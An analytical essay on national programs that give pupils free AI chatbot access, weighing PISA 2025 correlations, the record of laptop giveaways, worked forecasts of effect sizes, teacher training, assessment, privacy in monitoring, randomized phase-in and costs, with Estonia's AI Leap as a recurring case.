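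In early survey results from Slovakia's universities, more than nine in ten educators reported that ChatGPT Edu made them more productive, saving them around five hours a week. That is 12 times the 25 minutes that science teachers saved on lesson preparation in the English trial. The two groups do different jobs, and the Slovak educators may have counted time saved on research and administration as well. People are also bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, and a survey can't correct for that. A ministry would take a considerable risk by planning its staffing around the five-hour figure.

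### Chatbots and PISA scores

The largest set of learning data comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 round, the first since the release of ChatGPT. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who used AI for schoolwork such as summarizing texts, drafting or doing research scored lower in science than pupils who did not use AI. It adds that the relationship between AI use and performance depends on how pupils use AI and what for.

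Flint (2026), a company that sells AI software to schools, puts the gap at about 20 points and says nearly half of pupils now use chatbots for learning. In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026) equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning. PISA originally set its scale so that one standard deviation was 100 points, so the gap is about 0.2 SD.

PISA tests each pupil only once, so, as with Argentina's laptops, AI users and other pupils may have differed from the start. Pupils who find reading difficult, for instance, have more reason to ask for a summary, so users could score lower even if AI had no effect on them. News coverage still made the lower scores sound like an effect of AI, as in The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

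An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Imagine that half of all pupils score 440 and the other half 520, and that AI changes nobody's score. If 60 percent of the weaker pupils and 35 percent of the stronger ones use it, the averages are:

users: (0.60 × 440 + 0.35 × 520) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 469.5
non-users: (0.40 × 440 + 0.65 × 520) ÷ 1.05 ≈ 489.5

Nearly half of all pupils are users, and they score 20 points lower than non-users, much as in the reported figures. Comparing only pupils from similar families would remove part of such a gap, but not the part due to differences between children with similar parents. The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) describes the result more carefully than the headlines did, with higher performers "tend[ing] to be those who do not use" AI. That wording is compatible with an effect in either direction.

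The trend in average scores also makes it unlikely that chatbots lowered each user's score by 20 points. If nearly half of pupils had lost that much since 2022, the OECD average in science would have fallen by almost 10 points, other things being equal, but it fell by 3. Recovery from the pandemic's school closures could have hidden some of the damage, so this doesn't rule out a smaller loss. Reading scores fell by 14 points, but they had fallen by about as much between 2015 and 2022, before pupils had ChatGPT.

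Schleicher argues that AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch," and that technology harms pupils when it spares them the struggle of learning. He may well be right, but the evidence for this comes from experiments such as the Turkish trial, which assigned access to the chatbot at random. The pattern those experiments would lead us to expect also appears in PISA data from many countries, but we can't tell from those data how much of it AI caused.

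The 2025 PISA scores also can't be used to judge the new government programs, because pupils took the test before most of the programs began. Estonian pupils did not have the app when they earned the excellent results that supporters of AI Leap sometimes mention. Malta's scores fell by 13 points in science, 27 in mathematics and 31 in reading between 2022 and 2025, before the government gave anyone a subscription. If they fall again, critics will be tempted to blame the free subscriptions for a decline that began before them.

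In early results from a new PISA assessment, 64 percent of pupils were proficient in computational problem solving, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The full results, due in May 2027, will include more on how pupils learn with digital tools.

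## How far the laptop record predicts the effect of AI access

A government can forecast how free AI will affect learning before any trial of its program has finished. It can reason from what the assistant can do and how pupils will use it. Planners call this the inside view, and it tends to be optimistic because people who design a program can easily picture it working. The government can also take the outside view and start from how similar programs turned out.

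Reference-class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, traces it to Daniel Kahneman's research on decisions under uncertainty, which won him the Nobel prize in economics. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes the steps that Lovallo and Kahneman set out in 2003. Forecasters choose a class of comparable past projects, find how much their results varied, and place the new project at a suitable point in that range. If they expect it to do better or worse than average, they should be able to name the difference between it and the past projects that will cause this.

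Planners mostly use reference class forecasting to correct cost and schedule estimates for very large projects. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even for that use. Little more than a dozen usable studies of laptop programs exist, and their quality varies widely, so the method can give only a rough forecast.

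### A starting forecast from the device programs

The best trials, in Peru and California, ruled out gains in mathematics larger than about 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations (SD). Grades fell in Romania, and pupils in rural Peru probably became slightly more likely to repeat a year. The clearest gains came in Beijing and Mooresville, where pupils got teaching software or new lessons along with their laptops. A reasonable starting forecast for a giveaway without such support is therefore an average effect on test scores of about zero, probably between −0.1 and +0.05 SD, with some risk to grades.

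A safer prediction is that free access will make pupils better at using AI. Pupils' skill with their laptops rose by 0.4 SD in rural Peru and 0.8 SD in Lima, but Californian pupils, who already had access to computers elsewhere, gained no measurable computer skills. Where most pupils already use chatbots, their situation is closer to the Californians', so a free subscription will probably improve their AI skills less than the Peruvian figures suggest.

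Lovallo and Kahneman warn that choosing the reference class "involves both art and science," and the choice makes a large difference here. A Maltese teenager with a ChatGPT subscription resembles a Romanian teenager with a new home computer. Estonia's app, which came with teacher study circles, is more like internet access in Peruvian schools, where mathematics scores were 0.11 SD higher after five years. South Korea's AI textbooks were supposed to work like Mindspark, which raised mathematics scores by 0.22 SD in Rajasthan, but most pupils never opened the textbooks.

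The few AI trials that tested access with little or no guidance mostly fit a forecast of an effect near zero. The large loss at the University of Maryland is an exception, but it may be due to chance.

### Who accepts the comparison

The best-known warning based on laptops comes from Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF. He writes in *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity* (2025) that One Laptop per Child led to wasted spending and poor learning outcomes, and that unguided use of AI "may actively deskill students and teachers." The New York Times repeated the warning in an article about AI companies' national deals, which the Oman Observer published in January as *Tech giants are racing to embed AI in schools around the globe* (2026).

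Peru's laptops cost a lot and taught little, which supports the first half of Vosloo's warning, but they didn't make pupils or teachers less able, so they don't support the second. Vosloo bases the second half on an AI experiment by Gerlich with 150 participants in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. People who used AI without guidance tended to let it think for them, while those who followed structured prompts that made them pause and test their own assumptions reasoned more critically. The experiment tested how people think during a task, so it is only indirect evidence about what pupils would learn over a school year.

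In the World Bank's *Two visions for EdTech*, Frank van Cappelle of UNICEF and Cristóbal Cobo of the World Bank discuss another program, Hole in the Wall, which put shared computers in public places in India and let children use them without supervision. Children picked up digital skills quickly from one another, but boys usually dominated the computers, and in one place children from a marginalized caste were excluded. Van Cappelle and Cobo conclude that AI also needs adult guidance. Competition for the device may not carry over, since children don't have to share a chatbot on their own phones.

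Schleicher compares untested AI in schools to giving millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials. The comparison is a good argument for running trials, but it is less useful for predicting what happens if a government waits, because pupils can use an unapproved chatbot at home, unlike an unapproved vaccine.

*One Laptop Per Child*, a 2025 summary by the economists who followed Peru's laptop schools for ten years, ends by suggesting, as a subject for research, that AI may offer new ways to improve education cheaply and on a large scale. It does not use the laptop results to forecast the effect of AI.

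AI companies put more weight on how people use the tool. OpenAI's *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (2026) describes a "capability overhang," the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. According to OpenAI, even advanced student users make 90 to 99 percent less use of ChatGPT's capabilities than "power users" do. Students whose institutions provide ChatGPT Edu come closer to power users than people on the free version do, which OpenAI takes as a sign that structured access helps.

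That evidence doesn't address the concern about laptops, because OpenAI measured use, and pupils in Peru, including Lima, also learned to use their laptops well. Universities that buy ChatGPT Edu may also have more motivated or better-prepared students to begin with. Drew Bent, who leads education work at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was more cautious in the New York Times article, saying that companies and schools now need to find out what works and support it with data on outcomes.

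Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, makes the most important argument against a simple comparison. He argues that schools chose and bought almost all their earlier technology, while AI reached them without their choosing it. "A middle schooler has never dragged a smart board into a classroom," he says in an interview with Boryga, in *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*. He calls AI an "arrival technology" in *What past education technology failures can teach us*, republished by AM 920 The Answer. An article in Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, notes that pupils also brought their own laptops and phones to school, but slowly enough for schools to plan for it.

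If pupils would get AI anyway, a government program changes which AI they use and how they use it more than whether they have any. Reich still expects AI to have a limited effect on schools, good or bad, with modest gains that mostly help affluent schools. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), Reich bases this forecast on a century of technologies, from radio and filmstrips to online courses. This reference class is much wider than laptops alone, but it leads to a similar forecast.

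### Most pupils already have a chatbot

Of the differences between laptop programs and AI giveaways, existing use changes the forecast most. Rural Peruvian schools had hardly any computers before the laptops arrived, so the program created nearly all the access it paid for. By contrast, the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14 percent of 15-year-olds in OECD countries said in 2025 that they never or almost never used AI chatbots for schoolwork. Schleicher reports that 46 percent used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn, but only about one in five pupils used AI almost every day.

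Use was also common in some poorer countries. In Viet Nam, 52 percent of pupils drafted writing assignments with AI at least once a week, and more than 40 percent did so in the Philippines and Mongolia. Estonian pupils had started early. In spring 2024, Granström and Oppi surveyed 15,631 of them in grades 6 to 12 for *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* and found that most had already used at least one AI tool, mainly for homework, essays and other assignments.

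American surveys show that most teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but their estimates of how many differ. Pew found 54 percent in the latest survey covered by Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) summarizes two other surveys, which found 67 percent in late 2025 and 70 percent in spring 2026. The surveys covered slightly different ages and asked different questions, so these figures don't show a trend.

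Surveys by the research organization RAND give a better measure of growth because they asked about homework twice in the same year. The share of American pupils and college students using AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), which covers RAND's survey for Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026). If use grows that fast elsewhere, a program that takes two years to plan will reach far fewer non-users than its planners expected.

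If many pupils already use AI, the forecast should be for smaller benefits and smaller harms from giving them access. A subscription can't introduce pupils to copying answers or asking for explanations if they already do so with a free chatbot. It can still affect these pupils, because it brings a better model and a sign of official approval.

Governments can't easily reverse this by keeping AI out of school. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 44 percent of American teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on a school network or device, and 59 percent of those switched to a personal device. Iceland's national pilot gives AI only to teachers for now, partly out of concern that pupils would come to rely on it, but two of those teachers told The New York Times they worried that some pupils were already becoming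 dependent on AI outside school.

The OECD finds that the pupils who still do not use AI tend to come from poorer families, and suggests that some lack a device, a stable connection or a paid tool. A giveaway could therefore help make access more equal even if it adds few users. But any effect of that new access on learning, good or bad, would fall mainly on these poorer pupils, whom governments most want to help.

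### An assistant can do the homework or explain it

An AI assistant can do pupils' homework for them, whereas the concern with a laptop was that it could distract them from it. Of the American teenagers who use AI, 63 percent told Common Sense Media that they get answers to their schoolwork from it. In overlapping groups, a quarter hand in an answer unchanged, 31 percent rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 35 percent improve it with what they know. Such copying lowers the forecast because it removes practice that a pupil with an offline laptop would still have had to do. In the Turkish trial, pupils with a plain chatbot later did worse on an exam, which suggests that losing this practice can harm learning.

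AI can also explain a step the pupil didn't follow and adapt the next question, which raises the forecast. Nothing on Peru's laptops could have explained a mistake. Among AI users in the same survey, 66 percent said it helps them understand schoolwork and not just finish it faster. Pupils in the Turkish trial overestimated what they had learned, so that figure is weak evidence of learning. But guided lessons with AI in Nigeria produced large gains in English.

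The two differences would change the effect in opposite directions, so they make the forecast more uncertain more than they raise or lower it. The laptop studies found effects close to zero partly because the laptops changed schoolwork so little. An AI assistant can change it much more, so an average effect near zero could hide large gains for some pupils and large losses for others.

International test results also suggest that AI doesn't affect everyone the same way. In PISA, pupils who used AI weekly as a general learning aid scored about the same as pupils who never did. Those who drafted assignments with AI weekly or daily scored 29 points lower than non-users in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but frequent users scored 24 points higher than their classmates in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Because the direction of the gap changes from one country to another, it more plausibly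 reflects differences in who uses AI and how they use it than what AI does to learning.

The OECD concludes that wider access is unlikely to help without guidance. It notes that pupils who use AI frequently and practice judging its answers in school score slightly higher than other pupils. The conclusion may be right, but this is weak evidence for it. Well-off pupils are more likely to get this practice, and according to a footnote, pupils who get it do no better on average after accounting for family and school background.

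### Updates, running costs and hardware

Peru's laptops only got worse after they arrived, but an AI company can improve its assistant for every user overnight, without anyone visiting a school. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, by adding quizzes and a study mode that asks guiding questions.

Updates make the AI forecast somewhat more hopeful over time, but only if they help pupils learn. A better model also writes better essays for pupils, and they can ignore an optional study mode. More usefully, a government can ask the supplier to change how the assistant behaves for every pupil at once, as Estonia did. No ministry could have changed how a million Peruvian children used their laptops so quickly. But by the time researchers publish a trial, pupils may no longer be using the version it tested.

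Running costs affect how long any benefit lasts. A $200 laptop that works for five years costs $40 a year before repairs and support, while ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year at retail. A government that negotiates a large discount may pay much less, but it must pay every year. If it stops, pupils lose the paid version, though most can return to a free one. Stopping is also easier than with laptops, because a ministry that finds no benefit after a year isn't left with machines it has already bought. These costs don't change the expected effect on a pupil with access, but they limit how many years of access, or how much teacher support, a budget can buy.

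AI subscriptions also don't replace device programs, because pupils need something to use them on. The OECD reports that its members' schools had nine computers for every ten pupils in 2025, up from six in 2012. Many poorer countries are far behind. According to UNESCO figures reported by Edugist, 40 percent of primary schools worldwide had internet access, and only 32 percent of schools in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity. These figures are a few years old, but they suggest that a subscription alone would have little effect in many of these schools. Closing the gap has also become more expensive. EdTech Magazine's *How the Artificial Intelligence Boom Is Disrupting K–12 Device Buying* (2026) reports higher prices and longer waits for school devices in the United States.

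Where pupils lack devices, few will use an AI subscription, so its predicted effect is closer to zero. A government could give out both laptops and subscriptions, as Tamil Nadu does. The whole laptop record would then apply, including the risk of lower grades, and the AI would add its own benefits and risks.

### A worked forecast

An illustrative calculation shows how these differences combine, though no study has measured all of the numbers for any country. Suppose that guided use of AI raises a pupil's test scores by 0.20 SD and unguided use lowers them by 0.15 SD, both compared with not using AI. The gain is about what the Nigerian program achieved in English and is probably generous, since the tutoring version in the Turkish trial only avoided harm. The loss is a guess at a moderate effect.

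Suppose also that 30 percent of pupils don't use AI, that 60 percent of them take up the government's offer, and that half of these new users get guided use. The average effect across all pupils is:

0.3 × 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.0045 SD

No realistic study could detect an effect this small. In the ten-year Peruvian trial, which covered 531 schools, the standard error for second-grade mathematics was about 11 times as large as this effect. The result doesn't depend much on how many pupils count as lacking AI. If only the OECD's 14 percent of non-users count, the effect falls to about 0.002 SD. If everyone who doesn't use AI weekly to help them learn counts, the share is 54 percent and the effect is still only 0.008 SD.

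Now suppose the program also changes how existing users work. They make up 70 percent of pupils, and the program moves 30 percent of them from unguided to guided use. Each of these pupils avoids a loss of 0.15 SD and gains 0.20 SD, a difference of 0.35 SD:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.0735 SD

The total effect is then 0.078 SD, enough to move a median pupil to about the 53rd percentile. About 94 percent of that gain comes from pupils who already had AI. If these assumptions are even roughly right, a government that counts only new accounts will miss most of its program's effect.

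Whether the result is positive or negative depends on a few of the assumptions. New users gain on average only if more than about 43 percent of them (0.15 ÷ 0.35) have guided use. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Effect through new users (SD) | Effect through existing users (SD) | Average effect on all pupils (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only, half of new users guided | +0.0045 | 0 | +0.0045 |
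| The same, and 30% of existing users move to guided use | +0.0045 | +0.0735 | +0.078 |
| Access only, a quarter of new users guided | −0.011 | 0 | −0.011 |
| Guided use adds nothing but does no harm, and 30% of existing users move to it | −0.0135 | +0.0315 | +0.018 |
| Access only, and 10% of existing users move from guided to unguided use | +0.0045 | −0.0245 | −0.020 |
| Access only, 80% of pupils lack AI, a quarter of new users guided | −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |

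Moving existing users to guided use helps even if they learn nothing extra, because it stops the harm from unguided use. Moving them the other way does as much harm. If a free subscription to an ordinary chatbot drew only 2 percent of existing users away from guided use, the loss would cancel the whole benefit of the new access. Access alone has the largest effect where few pupils have AI, and the result there depends almost entirely on guidance. In the last row of the table, full guidance for new users would turn the loss of 0.030 SD into a gain of 0.096 SD.

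The gap between pupils can also widen even when the average effect is small. According to Langreo and Baker, American public school pupils whose parents have no four-year degree are more likely than their peers to use AI only for answers, and so are Black pupils. If most new users are poorer pupils, and only a quarter of new users get guided use, new users lose an average of about 0.06 SD, although the national average barely changes.

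The calculation leaves out anything that affects pupils who don't use AI, such as teachers who prepare better lessons with it or classes where copying becomes normal. It also treats guided and unguided use as separate, although a pupil may use a tutor at school and have a chatbot write an essay at home. This matters for the most favorable result in the table, which requires 21 percent of all pupils to replace unguided use with guided use. In Estonia, about 19 percent of eligible pupils used the national app each week after two months. Even if all of them had switched from unguided to guided use, the gain would have been about 0.067 SD, slightly less than the gain in the table.

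## What training, content and monitoring would have to achieve

If the forecast is roughly right, the effect of an AI program depends mostly on how many pupils stop having a chatbot do their work and start using it to think. Governments usually promise to achieve this through teacher training, suitable software and monitoring. A ministry can claim to have kept such promises after almost any program, so they are of little use unless it states in advance what it expects to observe and which results would count as failure.

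### Training that changes lessons

In spring 2026 the think tank ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. OpenAI used the survey in a November report, *Responsible AI in Education*, which Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarizes in Korean. The survey found that 79 percent of pupils had used AI for homework, but only 47 percent said anyone had shown them how. Among pupils without guidance from a teacher, 36 percent had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also set better homework or have keener pupils, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

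By the end of 2025, nine in ten Estonian school leaders had taken part in training from AI Leap, according to Apolitical. That is good coverage, but attendance figures can't show whether a chemistry teacher now sets different homework. Since teachers quickly forget one-off courses, a ministry should look for changes in teaching several months after the training.

Homework is the easiest place to check whether teacher training has had an effect. A ministry could collect a random sample of tasks from trained and untrained teachers, give them to an ordinary chatbot and have other teachers mark the answers. If the chatbot does equally well on both sets, the training has probably not changed the tasks. But current chatbots can do almost any written exercise a school sets, so even a good teacher may set tasks that a chatbot can do. What pupils do after the task matters more. They might explain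 their answer aloud, for instance, or solve a similar problem on paper. The ministry should therefore also record how much work pupils do without AI, and whether teachers use that work to find out what pupils have understood.

Some changes are visible only in the classroom. Observers could note whether pupils try a problem before they ask the AI, whether they check its answer and whether the teacher discusses mistakes. The observers should not know which schools have had the training. In Kenya, regular visits showed within months that teachers were struggling with part of the program.

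Estonia has nine regional managers who coordinate seminars for schools, according to Euronews, and they could organize such visits. But each manager has about 17 of the 154 upper secondary schools, so visiting every school monthly would take up most school days, even before counting the vocational and basic schools that joined in September. The managers would also be judging their own seminars, so outside observers would be better. Principals have a similar conflict of interest because they answer for the program's results in their schools.

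Principals control the time that training needs. Õpetajate Leht reports that Estonia's study circles succeed when the school's leadership supports them, and OpenAI's report recommends protected time for teachers. An inspector can easily check whether a school's timetable includes that time.

### A tool that withholds answers

The software should follow the national curriculum and leave part of the thinking to the pupil. Testers can check this before any pupil uses it by sending it several hundred typical requests, including attempts to trick it, and counting how often it gives a finished answer or a wrong explanation. Stanford SCALE's earlier 2026 review found tools with such restrictions more promising than general-purpose ones.

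But a tool can pass this test and still change little, because pupils can open an unrestricted chatbot in another tab. In The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap*, Riin Saadjärv of the Estonian education ministry says that pupils "didn't like it at all" at first, because they were used to getting quick answers from ChatGPT. Emma Loore Sinitamm, who oversees technology at a 1,100-pupil high school in Tallinn, expected most pupils there to prefer the programs they already used.

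The program should therefore be required to reduce unguided AI use. A pupil can meet its target for use by spending ten minutes with the school's tutor and then have ChatGPT write the essay, which would probably defeat the program's purpose.

Teachers can decide which tool pupils use in class and what they use it for, as in the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but at home pupils need their own reason to choose the slower tool.

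### Marks for work without AI

If homework counts toward the grade, a pupil who takes the answer from a chatbot gets a better mark for less effort, and has little reason to use a tutor that asks questions instead. If marks depend mainly on supervised work without AI, a finished answer helps much less, and a tutor that helps pupils prepare becomes more attractive. Ivo Visak of AI Leap asked in his interview with Thian why homework still matters when two thirds of a class can get the answers from AI. One reply is that pupils still need the practice, even if teachers stop giving marks for it.

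Exams alone probably won't stop the copying. The pupils in the Chinese study faced monthly exams and high-stakes entrance exams, yet many still seem to have let AI do their homework. An exam months away gives pupils little reason to struggle with tonight's exercises, especially if they overestimate what they have learned, as those in the Turkish trial did. Short, frequent tests would show them sooner what they haven't learned. A teacher could start a lesson by having everyone solve one of the homework problems on paper, with the numbers changed.

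The school can also use such tests to look for copying without reading pupils' chats. If homework marks rise while supervised marks fall, pupils are probably copying.

Supervised work takes up lesson time, which is too short for a long essay or research project. Teachers can talk to pupils about their projects instead, but five minutes each with 100 pupils takes more than eight hours. AI Leap's outside risk review lists unreliable assessment and overworked teachers as separate risks, but making assessment more reliable may add to teachers' workload.

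Greece requires some of these conditions. According to Park, a ministerial decision of May 2026 requires that trained teachers supervise AI use in participating secondary schools and that the schools set clear rules for exams and assignments. Inspectors can check that the rules exist, but they would need to look at pupils' work to know whether anyone follows them.

### Supervising pupils and protecting their privacy

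Monitoring can mean supervising pupils or checking whether the program works. To make supervision easier, the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* calls for tools that let teachers monitor pupils' interactions with AI.

Estonia decided against letting teachers read all of pupils' chats when it made the chats private correspondence. Visak compares chat records with genetic data and told Thian that pupils treat AI tools like "diaries," mixing schoolwork with personal matters. A teacher who read everything could learn details that aren't needed to teach a subject such as algebra, including information about a pupil's health, family or friendships.

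Close supervision could also backfire, because pupils who expect a teacher to read their chats have another reason to use a private chatbot. There they get neither the teacher's help nor the safeguards of the school's app. The Estonian app, for example, detects warning signs in a conversation and directs the pupil to local support services.

Supervision can be less intrusive. A pupil can hand in one conversation with an assignment, so that the teacher sees the reasoning behind that piece of work and nothing else. The software can show a teacher which topics the class found difficult without revealing who asked what, as long as the class is large enough to hide individuals. In Chile, parents who learned only how much data their children used were able to reduce that use. A ministry could reasonably require that teachers receive only information they will act on, and that pupils know beforehand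 what teachers can see.

### Why log-ins and ratings can't measure learning

To check the program itself, governments mostly use figures that suppliers collect automatically, such as log-ins. A pupil who logs in may be working through a proof or copying it. Rising use of a general chatbot could be a bad sign, because pupils who copy every assignment use it a lot. Hours spent on Mindspark were a better guide to learning because pupils spent them on exercises, and a randomized trial had shown that the program worked. No trial has yet shown that a national chatbot works.

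Low use is more informative. Log-ins can reveal that a program has failed, but not that it has succeeded.

Satisfaction is even harder to interpret when a tool deliberately makes pupils work. Park reports that 182 people gave Estonia's pupil app an average of 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic respondents minus the share of unenthusiastic ones, was −27.5. The app may be clumsy, which would be a reason to fix it. Or people may dislike it because it asks questions when they want an answer, which might be a reason to keep it as it is. The ministry could learn which explanation is closer to the truth only by testing what pupils have learned.

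OpenAI has moved toward this view. In May 2026, it counted completed training courses, prompts sent and favorable surveys among its "concrete signals of positive impact." By November, according to Park, its report stated that account activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. The accompanying announcement, *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, seems to have been milder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) reports that OpenAI called adoption and time savings encouraging early signs, but accepted that only evaluation over time can show whether pupils know more, think independently and remember what they learn.

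### Who controls the evaluation

The Turkish trial shows why it matters who chooses the measure. The plain chatbot raised pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. A supplier could have published only the practice scores without saying anything false. It could also test pupils immediately after a lesson, or end a trial before any losses appear.

Park reports that OpenAI now recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. OpenAI's own program doesn't clearly meet that standard. OpenAI wrote in May that its deployments use its own Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. It is also a partner in Estonia's trial, which gives it more influence than a company that only provides data.

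Evaluators need the supplier's help because only the supplier has complete usage records and knows when it changed the model. A government can require both kinds of information in the contract without giving the supplier a say in the questions, the analysis or the publication date. The evaluators should publish their plan before pupils sit the test and specify the main outcome in it, so that nobody can choose a more flattering one later.

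The ministry that launched a program shouldn't control the evaluation either, because it also wants the results to look good. The most revealing figures on South Korea's AI textbooks came from the state auditor, which had neither sold nor commissioned the textbooks.

### Phasing schools in by lottery

National exam results won't be enough to establish whether giving pupils AI helps them learn. *Friend or foe?* (2026), from the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, reports that pupils learn more when they engage constructively with AI and can learn less when they use it mechanically. It says PISA 2025 confirmed this, but PISA can show only that different kinds of users have different scores. Trials from elsewhere are also an uncertain guide. Only five of the new student studies in Stanford SCALE's November review took place in American schools,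 and the reviewers warn against applying the findings broadly even within the United States.

A government usually can't start its program everywhere at once, and it can use the staggered start to get much better evidence. It can group willing schools by size and region, then draw lots within each group to decide which start this year and which start next year. All pupils take paper tests without AI before the program begins and at the end of the first year, after which the remaining schools join. The difference in scores between the early and late starters measures the effect of offering AI access.

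Pupils in the waiting schools will go on using ordinary chatbots. The comparison is still valid, because the government needs to know whether its program is better than what pupils would do without it.

A more serious limitation is that a one-year comparison could miss most of the loss, which took about two years to appear in full in the Chinese study. If schools joined in three waves a year apart, the last wave would wait two years and provide a longer comparison.

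Estonia gave up this option for its upper secondary schools by including all of them from the first day. According to Apolitical, the reason was equal access, so that the tools pupils could use would not depend on their school. This is a serious argument, especially as Estonia also feared that unguided use would widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. But it is weaker because the program is not known to help and most pupils were already using AI.

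Estonia made many pupils wait anyway. Under the original timetable in the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, vocational schools and new tenth-graders would start a year after the first pupils. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that he knew of no vocational school that didn't want to join, and that the delay had annoyed some of their principals. A lottery covering both vocational and academic schools, with the same number of places, would have made no more pupils wait. Because Estonia phased schools in by type, a comparison between early and late starters mostly shows how vocational schools differ from academic ones.

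Governments that prioritize equal access can run a randomized trial by giving every school the tool at once and drawing lots to decide which schools get coaching and lesson visits first. Such a trial can't measure the effect of access, but where most pupils already have a chatbot, the effect of support is the more important unknown. Estonia's trial could still take this form. Apolitical reports that it will examine the conditions under which the app affects learning, but doesn't say what the researchers will assign at random.

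### How small an effect a trial could detect

A lottery is useful only if it includes enough schools. If half of the schools start early, the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about:

2.8 × √[(4/J)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)]

J is the number of schools and m is the number of pupils tested in each. ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. The expression in the second pair of brackets measures how much a school's average score varies. Comparing two groups of J/2 schools multiplies this by 4/J, and the square root gives the standard error of the estimated effect. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a result significant at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of getting such a result if the effect is real.

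Estonia's pilot year had 154 schools with about 130 eligible pupils each. If ρ is 0.15, the calculation is:

2.8 × √[(4/154)(0.15 + 0.85/130)] ≈ 0.18 SD

That isn't good enough, because few of the school programs in the laptop and AI trials had effects that large. If earlier test scores explain 70 percent of the differences between schools, adjusting for them leaves only 0.045 of the 0.15 unexplained and lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.10 SD.

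| Schools | Pupils tested per school | Earlier scores used | Smallest effect reliably detected (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 130 | No | 0.18 |
| 154 | 130 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 154 | 30 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 500 | 30 | Yes | 0.07 |

Testing more pupils in the same schools adds little precision. With 30 pupils per school instead of 130, the ministry would test about 4,600 pupils instead of 20,000 and lose only 0.02 SD of precision. If two supervised tests cost €50 per pupil, testing the smaller group would cost about €230,000, less than 6 percent of AI Leap's €4 million budget for the pilot year.

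Adding schools helps much more. If the true gain were 0.078 SD, the hopeful case in the worked forecast, a trial in 154 schools would find a statistically significant effect only about 57 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 270 schools with 130 pupils each. Larger countries have enough schools, and smaller ones could run the same trial together. No country could detect the forecast gain of 0.0045 SD from access alone, since that would take about 80,000 schools.

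The figures also depend on ρ, which could easily be 0.30 where schools select pupils by ability. The smallest effect detectable with 154 schools, after adjusting for earlier scores, would then rise from 0.10 to 0.14 SD.

Low use also makes an effect harder to detect. If only Estonia's weekly users, about 19 percent of eligible pupils, benefited from the app, they would have to gain more than 0.5 SD on average to raise the average for all eligible pupils by 0.10 SD. A trial with so little use could rule out a large average effect, but it would provide little evidence about whether the app helps the pupils who use it.

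### The cost of training beside the cost of licences

Governments seldom publish separate costs for training and licences. For Estonia's pilot year, Apolitical gives only the total. ChatGPT Plus for every eligible pupil and teacher would have cost about $6 million at retail, more than the whole budget. The program must therefore have paid much less than the retail price per person, especially as the budget also had to cover support for teachers.

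The budget per person was due to fall as the program grew. *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout* cites a Financial Times report that put the budget at €3.2 million for the first year, which is less than Apolitical's figure, and €6 million for 2026. Divided among the pupils and teachers in the ministry's original timetable, that is about €139 per person in the first year and €95 in the second. Some of the fall would be harmless, because Estonia only has to develop the app once. But coaching costs nearly as much per person in a larger program, and a program under pressure to save money can easily cut it.

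The main cost of training may not appear in the program's budget at all, because it consists of teachers' time. Suppose all 4,900 teachers attend 15 study circles a year, each lasting an hour and a half, and an hour of a teacher's time costs €20:

4,900 × 15 × 1.5 × €20 ≈ €2.2 million

On these assumptions, study circles would cost €450 per teacher, or about €110 for each of the 20,000 eligible pupils. That is less than half the dollar retail price of a year of ChatGPT Plus, but the total would be more than half of the pilot year's budget. The cost per pupil is high because only two grades were eligible, which left about four pupils per teacher. With 12 pupils per teacher, it would be less than €40.

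Teachers might have time for the study circles, which would take 22.5 hours. According to Park, 723 Estonian teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, or about 63 hours over a 35-week school year. But the saved hours help pupils only if schools let teachers spend them on better lessons.

Paying outside trainers can also be expensive. According to ERR News' *Estonia launches €5 million Eesti.ai training procurement*, a separate Estonian program to increase AI use at work is buying €5 million of training, more than AI Leap's entire pilot-year budget. The program serves adults in other jobs, so the figure isn't a price for teacher training, but it suggests that a ministry shouldn't treat training as a small extra on top of the licences.

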